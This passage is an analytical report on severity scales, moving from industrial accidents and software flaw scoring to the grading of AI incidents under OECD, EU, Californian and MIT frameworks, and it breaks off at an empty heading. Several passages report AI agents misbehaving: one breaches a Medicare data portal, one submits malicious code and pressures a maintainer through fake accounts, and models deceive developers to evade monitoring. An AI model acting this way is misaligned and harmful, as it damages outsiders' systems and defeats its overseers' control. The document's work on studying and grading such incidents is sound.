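Accidents are often first rated before the facts are known. In 2006, France addressed this by applying the four indices of its industrial accident scale in two stages, according to the Ministère de l'Écologie et du Développement Durable's *Informer la société civile des incidents survenant dans les installations Seveso*. Soon after an event, the site's operator publishes only the index for dangerous substances released. The human, environmental and economic indices follow after an inquiry. Operators rate their own accidents at both stages, under the supervision of government inspectors. Industry associations supported the early index as a voluntary measure.

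The early index depends only on how much of a substance escaped or exploded, which an operator can often estimate quickly, without guessing at injuries or clean-up costs. The later indices add to the first without contradicting it, whereas an overall level assigned early might have to be withdrawn.

However, people may read the early index as a rating of the whole accident. The ministry warned that the index does not represent the gravity of the consequences, which also depend on who was exposed and how well they were protected. The 2001 Toulouse explosion was equivalent to 20 to 40 tonnes of TNT, which is level 4 for explosives. But it killed at least eight people outside the site, and six deaths among the public are enough for level 6 on the human index.

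An early rating also depends on the operator's honesty. After the 1976 accident near Seveso, the company waited a day to tell the authorities about a release of herbicide and ten days to mention dioxin. If the company had calculated the index in the first week, it would have left out dioxin, the substance that mattered most. Estimates of the amount of dioxin still range from 0.2 to 40 kilograms, a 200-fold difference that would cross at least two of the index's tenfold steps.

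Scales also need a rule for when to reopen a rating. NIST used to reanalyse every flaw whose record changed. Since April 2026 it has done so only when it knows that a change materially affects its analysis, or when a user asks and NIST has time. This saves work, but an outdated score can remain until a user asks for a new analysis.

Revisions are easier to trust when the record shows who made them. NIST publishes a dated history of changes to each flaw's record, which Zhang and colleagues used to tell who had scored the flaw first. But until March 2025, NIST's system could not attribute a score to an outside source. NIST therefore refused to use CISA's scores because they would have looked like its own, and the backlog grew while its analysts repeated the work.

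### Ratings that trigger payments and deadlines

People who lose money because of a rating have a reason to want it changed. Many home insurance policies on the US coast have a separate, larger deductible for hurricane damage, and whether it applies often depends on how the weather authorities classified the storm. A lower classification then benefits homeowners at insurers' expense. The forecasters don't sell insurance or pay claims, so they have no direct financial reason to bias the classification.

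Software vendors have a reason to understate severity because they score their own products. *CVSS* (2026), an article from the German technology publisher heise, calls it an open secret that vendors play down their flaws. NIST officials also told the inspectors that submitted scores may be biased, but the officials provided no evidence.

The data of Zhang and colleagues only weakly support this suspicion. In their statistical model, vendors score about 0.3 points below NIST when the two disagree. The researchers report that vendors tend to score 1.2 points higher than NIST, but that figure compares vendors with other registering bodies and leaves out the model's baseline of −1.5. Security researchers, who usually have no product to protect, score about 2 points below NIST, so commercial interest is unlikely to be the main reason for low scores. Part of the gap may come from NIST, whose analysts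 sometimes assume the worst when a description leaves out key information.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who report flaws through bug bounty platforms may push ratings up instead, by emphasising the damage to qualify for a reward. They did not test this, and the platforms' scores were not significantly higher than those of other registering bodies.

A participant in the survey by Wunder and colleagues gave the clearest admission of shading a rating, and money was not the motive. The formula's score for a missing precaution seemed too high, so the participant arbitrarily answered that an attacker would need physical access, to force a low score. Raters who work backwards from the score they consider right will undermine any formula, even if they have nothing to gain.

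A rater has more to gain from shading a score when the score itself triggers the consequence. US federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix any flaw in the government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A lower CVSS score would not give them more time, because CISA decides what goes into the catalogue, based on evidence of attacks. The payment-card industry's pass mark is more vulnerable to shading, because lowering a flaw's score from 4.0 to 3.9 can turn a fail into a pass.

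Researchers could check whether vendors shade their scores by counting how many fall just below 4.0, 7.0 and 9.0, and comparing that with the count for NIST's scores of the same flaws. A higher count for vendors would be much better evidence of shading than a difference in average scores. The older records contain enough flaws scored by both for this test, but there will be far fewer among flaws registered since April 2026 because NIST changed its policy.

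## How AI incidents are graded now

People who record AI incidents have no common severity scale like the one for software flaws, which vendors and government analysts both use even though they often disagree about a flaw's score. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. So far there are international definitions, a few laws that require companies to report the worst events, and several research projects that assign severity levels.

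### The OECD's five terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates harm that happened from harm that could plausibly happen, then divides each by severity.

| Severity of the harm | It happened | It could plausibly happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm on the OECD's list | AI incident | AI hazard |
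| A death, or serious harm of another listed kind | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
| Disruption of a community or society that may exceed its capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

The list covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes financial loss. One death always makes an incident serious. For other harms, Perset and Aranda set no numerical thresholds and leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

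Actual harm therefore has three ordinal levels and potential harm has two. Keeping the two scales separate prevents a near miss from being mistaken for a disaster, but the "serious hazard" level covers everything from one possible death to the collapse of a society.

The label "hazard" also doesn't show how close an event came to causing harm. Perset and Aranda apply it to near misses and to risks that arise from a system's design or training before anything has gone wrong. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news reports, classes an AI pilot for an unmanned combat jet as a hazard. The pilot had beaten humans only in simulation, but the monitor's AI-generated explanation cites the injuries such a system could cause in combat. If an AI system had been flying the airliner that pulled up 60 feet above a taxiway in San Francisco, that event would be a hazard too. Aviation's risk scheme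 would distinguish the two cases by the defences that remained.

An older scale in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, grades actual and potential harm together. Its "severe" level includes events in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A fatal crash and a near miss can therefore get the same rating, whereas INES limits how high a near miss can be rated.

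### Legal thresholds

The OECD based its "serious incident" on the one in the European Union's AI Act. Article 3(49) of the Act, in the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
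- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Mengesha and colleagues criticize the definition for leaving out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. It might exclude a regional blackout that ends after a day, for example, because the disruption has to be irreversible. But the definition is very broad in its treatment of fundamental rights law, since a breach doesn't have to be serious to count.

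California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. As enacted in 2025, it defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
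- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The figures for catastrophic risk equate one death or serious injury with $20 million of damage, but a single injury is enough if the developer has lost control of the model. Only the last condition can apply when no harm has occurred.

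Three invented events show how differently the definitions work. The answers are one reasonable reading of each text.

| Event | OECD term | EU "serious incident"? | California "critical safety incident"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advanced chatbot encourages a user's suicide, and the user dies | Serious AI incident | Yes | No, unless the developer had lost control of it |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her sex | AI incident; serious only if the violation is | Yes | No |
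| An advanced model deceives its developer and evades monitoring, without causing harm | AI hazard or serious AI hazard | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

An incident can meet a definition without anyone having to report it. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems and general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required companies to report AI incidents as such. Researchers who want to grade incidents therefore rely mostly on the news.

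### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the harm in each record of the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They are physical harm, financial loss, harmful content, unequal treatment, and damage to infrastructure, property, the environment, civil rights, democratic norms and privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

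The table gives shortened thresholds for four of the original ten, from MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*. Researchers gave this version to experts for a forecasting study. The researchers had adapted it from CSET's framework and a scale by Simon Mylius, who built the tracker's rating tool. The tracker's thresholds may therefore differ in detail.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
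|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
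| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy |

These levels are much wider than those of INES, where each step is about a tenfold increase in severity. A plane crash that kills 150 people and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, on any estimate of its death toll, are both at level 4 for physical harm. Wide levels make disputes about the facts matter less, but they hardly separate the incidents that people most want to compare.

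*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) offers the levels only as a relative measure within each kind of harm, so they are not meant to match across columns. Election interference is a level 2 harm to democracy and a loss of $10,000 is a level 2 financial harm, but the two are not meant to be equally bad. The tracker avoids equating them by publishing a profile that shows the level for each kind of harm.

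However, like the European industrial scale, the tracker does not separate "none" from "unknown", because MIT's "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data from June 2026, which had separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Of 1,498 incidents, 1,166 (78%) were rated 1 for direct financial loss. Those incidents may have caused small losses, no losses or losses that no journalist mentioned. The older scale on the AI Incident Database did have an "unclear/unknown" option, which raters chose for 16 incidents, compared with 12 for "moderate".

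Ten incidents received a 5 for direct financial loss. If the tracker's threshold is near the one in the table, each of them cost tens of billions of dollars or more. That seems high even for one incident, so these ratings are worth checking by hand.

Giudici and colleagues also rank the kinds of harm in two ways. The first ranking uses an index of how unevenly incidents are spread over the levels. Environmental harm comes first and malicious content last, and they suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look when governments set priorities. But the index is high whenever nearly all incidents share one level, and nearly all environmental incidents are at level 1. Giudici and colleagues themselves warn that concentration does not measure severity. The second ranking uses how far direct ratings lean towards the upper levels, and it puts malicious content first and environmental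 harm last. It is the better guide to which harms are worse when they occur.

### What counts as one incident

Severity also depends on how people divide events into incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats a single harmful event or continuous episode as one incident, and counts later lawsuits and fines as part of it. The study uses a language model to group records of the same incident, with instructions to keep records separate when the match is uncertain, because losing an incident through a wrong merge is worse than leaving a duplicate.

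If a chatbot contributed to ten suicides, they could be counted as ten level 3 incidents on the physical scale above or as a single level 3 incident. Mengesha and colleagues found just 12 records from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, but estimated that those records covered between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations. Some records described one person, while others summarised a problem across a whole service.

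MIT acknowledges that rating incidents individually misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The OECD's definitions cover these harms in principle, because a "series of events" can be a serious incident even if each event was minor.

### Language models as raters

The tracker's ratings come from a language model that reads the reports on each incident. Mylius used a model because people would not be able to keep up if the number of reports rose sharply, and because a model can re-rate every old incident when the scale changes. In his tool, the model first summarised the reports and listed the harms, then rated their severity from that list alone, because journalists' commentary had contributed to errors.

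In April 2025, Mylius reported that spot checks suggested the tracker's severity rating differed from a person's by 1 or 2 points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Differences were more common for kinds of harm that depend on wording than for those with numbers, which fits the view in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* that data on tangible harm are more consistent. The spot checks are weak evidence of how the present tracker performs, because the scale then changed from 0–10 to 1–5, according to *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025). A two-point error covers a fifth of the old range and half of the new one.

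A more careful test came a year later. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm each. MIT measured their agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

Weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

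Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. The two reviewers had an agreement score of 0.31, conventionally labelled "fair", which means their squared differences averaged 69% of what chance would produce. Doctors and nurses grading harm to newborns had an agreement score of 0.69 on a closely related measure.

Several of the eight language models matched or beat 0.31, but this is a low standard, and the comparison favours the models. MIT compared the two reviewers' first ratings with each other, but compared each model with the consensus the reviewers reached after discussion. That consensus should be easier to match than either reviewer's first ratings, because discussion probably corrected some slips. A fairer test would also compare each model with the reviewers' individual ratings.

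MIT ran each model three times to see whether its answers stayed the same. Across severity and four other classifications, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human standard for severity, so a good score on ten incidents does not guarantee that a model will rate consistently.

Another classification was the risk category that the EU's AI Act would assign to the system. Four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers on it less than chance would predict. Opus 4.6 reached the human standard after MIT clarified the instructions, but MIT had developed the clarifications using the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study that will hold back some incidents for testing.

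The tracker's ratings are good enough to find incidents that deserve a closer look, but not yet to settle which of two incidents was worse. MIT itself calls the patterns in its data only indicative.

### The same levels in an expert forecast

The thresholds in the table come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of future harm that surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, such as cyberattacks and false information. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts behind the Enhanced Fujita scale worked in much the same way.

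For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was by 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if companies and governments took no extra precautions.

Experts who thought a risk could cause several kinds of harm had to use the highest level. This maximum rule depends on the columns being equivalent, which Mylius does not claim. Dividing the lowest financial loss at each level by the lowest number of deaths gives $1 million per death at levels 3 and 4, but only $100,000 at level 5. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the 1 million at its level.

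The boundary for catastrophic financial loss was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after a pilot, because estimates put current damage above the old figure. They left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The scale for property has the same gap, and Hurricane Sandy, which did more than $70 billion of damage, would fall into it.

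The pilot also exposed a larger problem, which is that the question put to the experts didn't specify whether to consider a single incident or total harm worldwide over five years. Mylius's scale rates single incidents, but the cited damage estimate is for the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, which adds up many attacks. A loss of $100 billion is extraordinary for one incident but much less so for five years of harm across the world. Some of the high probabilities of catastrophe may therefore reflect many smaller harms added together.

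Saeri and colleagues also report an average level for each risk. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" both average 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may not be real, but averaging ordinal levels would hide it even if it were.

### Weights for driving incidents

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, gave 75 incidents numerical weights based on their severity levels in order to add the incidents together. The incidents involved self-driving and driver-assistance systems and occurred between July 2014 and February 2025.

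| Level | Weight | Incidents | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 Minor | 3 | 39 | 117 |
| 3 Substantial | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 Severe | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The two lowest levels contain 96% of the incidents. Abraham and colleagues assigned the levels using the tracker's rating of each incident's overall impact on national security, which they acknowledge is a poor substitute for measuring injuries. The 96% figure therefore does not show that driving incidents are nearly always mild.

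The three "substantial" incidents were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. The 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian are not among them, so both were "minor" at most, with less than a third of the weight of the allegations against Tesla. Each crash would be at level 3 on the physical scale above.

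This affects the main result. The number of incidents per month showed no clear trend, while the weighted total rose slightly, though not by enough to meet the usual standard for significance (p = 0.078). Abraham and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that incidents may be getting more serious. But both deaths fall in the first half of the period, so giving them more weight would probably weaken or remove the rise.

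The weights are a convention, and they make 50 negligible incidents equal to one severe incident. With the physical thresholds above, 50 incidents that caused minor injuries at most would count as much as one that killed 100 people. Anyone who needs a weighted total should try several sets of weights and report whether the trend appears under all of them. Abraham and colleagues recommend that future reports use an established injury scale such as KABCO, which US police use to classify crashes from property damage to death.

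News reports also miss many small events. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most 4 driving incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The two series were weakly correlated (0.12). A complete record would probably contain an even larger share of mild incidents.

### Levels for models and data

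Several other proposals from 2026 also use levels, but they grade what an AI system could do or what went into it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, similar in name to laboratory biosafety levels, to grade the data used to train biological models from 0 to 4. Level 1 is for data that could teach a model general patterns in the genomes of certain viruses. Level 4 is for data that could teach it what makes variants of likely pandemic viruses more transmissible or more virulent than those in nature.

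*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts the capabilities of biological AI into risk tiers, based on how useful they are for misuse, who can access them and how bad the consequences could be. It presents the tiers as a rough aid to coordination, not a validated score.

AI companies also set capability thresholds for their own models, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, the company provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed it, as a precaution. Like an asteroid's Torino level, this was a judgement about potential harm, and it did not require anyone to have misused the model. The threshold does not measure the harm from any actual misuse, which could range from a failed experiment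 to a thousand deaths.

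## Which design choices transfer to AI incidents

Most of the older scales exist to inform a decision, such as whether to evacuate a coastal town or investigate a flight. For AI incidents, one such decision is when a country should involve others in its response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for making this decision and applies it to ten incidents, which is a rare test of an AI severity scale on hard cases.

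### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The procedure has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries mobilise together, "alert" means that they share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response. Raters work through eight questions, simplified here:

1. Was AI a cause? If not, discard.
2. Is the system in scope? If not, discard.
3. Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, has somebody stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or has a developer lost the ability to stop its system? If so, escalate at once.
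4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? If so, rate the harm of the whole group.
5. Has any one kind of harm reached level 4 or 5 on MIT's five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has harm occurred in several countries, or does stopping its spread require action abroad? If so, escalate.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have reached level 4, caused by a fault that other systems may share? If so, alert. If not, discard.

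| Incident | Outcome | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm to infrastructure |
| Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Harm in at least twelve jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
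| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm worldwide | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| A coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Possible harm if many agents did the same |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged poison plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
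| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 as a group |
| A linked network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Level 4 or 5 as a group |

Gomez and colleagues also varied the facts of the cases. If AI had helped with the poison, for example, the Indian case would have gone from discard to immediate escalation.

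The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and assigned the outcomes, and the last two incidents overlap. The exercise can therefore expose faults in the procedure, but it can't show that other raters would reach the same results. One outcome doesn't follow from the written criteria. The team discarded the targeting case because it was military, despite an estimated severity of 5, but the second criterion doesn't exclude any domain.

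The fifth criterion failed most clearly. The Grok images and the psychological harm from chatbots each reached level 3 for several kinds of harm and level 4 for none. The maximum rule counts only the highest level, so each incident was rated 3 overall, however many kinds of harm reached that level. Both incidents escalated because the harm had crossed borders, not because of their severity rating.

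However, Gomez and colleagues are inconsistent about this. Their summary of results gives the psychological harm an aggregate level of 4, because of deaths and hospital stays, and their discussion gives the Grok images an aggregate level of 4 or 5. The same team gave the same incidents different levels, which is evidence that the scale doesn't fit them.

### Four reasons for missed incidents

Gomez and colleagues blame four features of current rules for missed incidents:

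- Most rules wait for confirmed harm. A developer may know that somebody has stolen a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them.
- Rules assess incidents one at a time, so many small harms with a common cause never reach a threshold.
- Some thresholds are legal concepts that nobody can test quickly. An engineer has no obvious way to monitor for a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.
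- Rules expect an event with a beginning, whereas psychological harm from chatbots is a standing condition.

They address the second problem by grouping incidents that share a cause and occur close together. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. EU rules for banks already group related computer failures over six months. But any fixed window can split a slow campaign. If the next incident in the Russian operation had come too late, it would not have been grouped with the earlier ones, and the procedure has no way to reopen a group when new evidence connects the incidents.

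### Three cases under rival designs

The Grok incident consists of a vast number of small harms. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) cites an estimate by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that Grok made around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000 and applied that proportion to the about 4.6 million images Grok had made in all.

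With a sample that large, chance could shift the 65% share by less than one percentage point. Classification is a bigger source of error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group classified the images with an AI tool and did not look at users' prompts, so the total includes pictures of invented people. The OECD's AI-generated summary calls all 3 million non-consensual, which the data do not support. The New York Times gave a lower figure of 1.8 million images of women in nine days.

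In the second case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The third took place in July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards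 off.

The grades below are illustrative. Most use the MIT scale, on which a single death is level 3. The conduct row uses an invented scale that grades what the system did, regardless of the consequences. Level 0 means the system did what its users asked, level 1 means it exceeded its instructions inside its developer's own systems, level 2 means it acted against an outsider's system without permission, and level 3 means it also deceived people to do so.

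| Design | Grok images | Medicare breach | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm, each image or action alone | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Actual harm, whole episode, maximum rule | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Profile of actual harm | Content 3; rights and privacy 3 or 4 | Privacy 1 or 2; the rest 1 | 1 throughout |
| Plausible worst case | 4 | Up to 4, depending on what data the agent could have reached | Up to 4, depending on how many people use the software |
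| One number, with potential harm capped at 2 | 3 or 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Conduct ladder | 0 | 2, or 3 if it deceived anyone | 3 |
| Gomez and colleagues' procedure | Escalate | Alert, if the worst case is 4 | Alert, if the worst case is 4 |

Grok's severity level is uncertain mainly because nobody has published how many people the images showed. In the thresholds that Saeri and colleagues used, level 4 means systematic rights violations affecting hundreds of thousands of people or more, or a privacy breach affecting over a million. The three million images could show enough people to meet either threshold, or a few thousand people many times each.

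### Event or effects

The three cases rank in the opposite order on the conduct ladder from their order by actual harm. Similarly, the Chilean earthquake had a higher magnitude than the Haitian one but killed fewer people. AI incidents therefore need separate ratings for the event and its effects.

The main practical reason for an event rating is speed. A developer can often tell from its logs that an agent entered somebody else's system long before anyone knows what harm followed. Ortega would require developers to give notice within 24 hours of discovering an event that weakens their safety argument, which they could do without estimating harm. For industrial accidents, France already rates the release before its consequences.

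The Grok case is a decisive argument against using a conduct rating alone, but a much weaker one against publishing it next to a rating of effects. A regulator with only a conduct rating would have ignored the one case of the three with a large number of victims, because the chatbot was following requests.

Conduct ratings would also penalise those who test most thoroughly, since a laboratory that tested nothing would have a clean record. The UK institute found its incident by running a test with safeguards off, just as research radars detect strong winds where researchers drive them. Each rating should therefore state whether the conduct occurred in a test or in ordinary use, and which safeguards were active.

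### Candidates for an AI "magnitude"

Seismologists can rate an earthquake without counting its victims because they can measure its seismic moment. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for AI incidents, though there are several candidates.

Training computation is measurable, and California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. But training computation describes the model rather than the event, so every incident involving the same model would have the same magnitude. It also may not identify the dangerous models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The paper proposes judging risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. These criteria are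 sensible, but they would produce an ordinal scale rather than a measurement.

A logarithmic scale can grade incidents by their number of harmful outputs. Three million images would score 6.5 and 1.8 million would score 6.3, so the dispute over the Grok total would barely affect the score. The scale is useful for comparing image incidents with each other but not with break-ins, because a single successful break-in would score 0 however much harm it did.

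For systems that spread by themselves, a severity scale could use the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. Starting from one machine, a worm with a reproduction number of 3 would infect about 59,000 more in its tenth generation (3¹⁰), while one with a reproduction number of 0.9 would die out. The reproduction number comes closest to a physical measurement, but investigators would need to trace infections across many companies' machines to estimate it, and it would not apply to any of the three cases above.

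Raters therefore cannot give AI incidents a general magnitude for now. They can still report a measured quantity suited to the type of incident, such as images produced, accounts opened or machines infected, as long as nobody compares the numbers across types.

### Actual and potential harm

Potential harm belongs on its own axis, as in Europe's aviation scheme. The Medicare breach and the UK test both matter mainly for what could have happened, and a single score can't show that, whether or not the scale caps scores for near misses. With the cap, a near miss that could have exposed a million patients gets a 2, the same as a real leak of a few hundred people's data. Without it, the UK test, which hurt nobody, could get the same score as the Grok images.

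But that scheme depends on an agreed list of barriers, and nobody has one for AI agents. According to Gomez and colleagues, the OECD merged near misses into its broader "hazard" category because experts could not reliably distinguish them from other events that caused no harm. This is the most serious problem with transferring any design choice from aviation.

A partial answer is to record the facts about defences without weighting them. In the UK test, investigators can establish that internet access was on, that the cyber safeguards were off, and whether the maintainer or somebody else stopped the code. Raters would then choose among a few descriptions, such as "several defences left", "one left" and "only luck", and add numerical weights only once they have more cases. For the few dangers in the third criterion, where waiting could be disastrous, a fixed list of reportable events is better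 than any probability estimate.

Raters also need reports of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no widely adopted system for collecting them. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI calls for some near-miss data, but Gomez and colleagues point out that a company may supply it only with a report on a serious incident, up to 60 days after resolving that incident. A near miss unconnected to a serious incident may never appear in such a report.

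### Levels, numbers and profiles

Wide levels suit AI incidents because the facts are so uncertain. The two estimates for Grok differ by a factor of less than two, which is small compared with tenfold steps. However, a small difference near a border can change the level. If the images showed 990,000 people, the privacy rating would be 3, and another 20,000 people would raise it to 4. Publishing the estimated number and its range next to the level would show readers how close the incident is to the border.

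A continuous severity score would avoid sudden jumps between grades, but somebody would have to decide how many misused photographs count as much as one death. *AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids such weights. It uses only a ranking by severity of the groups that AI harms, then calculates how concentrated a type of harm is among them. This needs fewer assumptions than a weighted total. But the result describes a collection of incidents, so it cannot grade a single one, and people may dispute the ranking as much as they would dispute the weights.

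Different kinds of harm are best recorded as a profile, with a separate rating for each, for the reasons that led France to publish four indices. The profile has to be short enough for a newspaper to print in full. Giudici and colleagues worked with 30 severity ratings per incident, which is too many for that.

The proposed hurricane scale raises a storm's category by one when two hazards share a rating of 3, but this rule works poorly for AI incidents whose harm categories overlap. Surge and rain are separate hazards, whereas one altered photograph counts as harmful content, a violation of rights and a loss of privacy. Applied to the Grok incident, the rule would turn several 3s into a 4 by counting the same injury two or three times. A scale with more overlapping categories would produce higher ratings for the same harm.

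It would be better to repair the thresholds within each category. Level 4 for harmful content currently requires something like a nationwide disinformation campaign. A threshold for the number of people depicted would fit the Grok case directly. Gomez and colleagues also want a higher rating when victims are children or otherwise vulnerable, which the MIT scale did not allow for. The European industrial scale already sets lower thresholds for deaths among the public than among employees. Separate thresholds for children would work the same way, and people could see and debate them.

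### Self-rating or outside rating

Developers should give the first rating and somebody else should give the final one. Developers have to go first because they hold most of the evidence. EU law gives companies 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, to report a serious incident, which is rarely long enough for an outsider to reconstruct what an agent did.

The Medicare case shows why the developer's rating can't be final. A government that learns of a breach three months late can't correct the rating in the meantime. Even a developer that reports openly has a conflict of interest. In the espionage case, Anthropic built the model, detected the misuse, investigated it and published the findings, and outsiders could not verify the main claims.

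An outside body cannot rate an incident without evidence of what happened, and a model's own account is poor evidence. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them. Investigators therefore need logs that the model could not have altered. Companies should have to preserve those logs from the moment they suspect an incident, or investigators may lose them, as they lost the cockpit recording from San Francisco.

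Outside rating could also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to somebody who can fine them. They suggest separate systems, as in US aviation, where the regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. For AI, this favours confidential reporting of near misses, without public ratings of named companies, and compulsory reporting and outside rating of incidents that did serious harm.

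### Where the comparison breaks down

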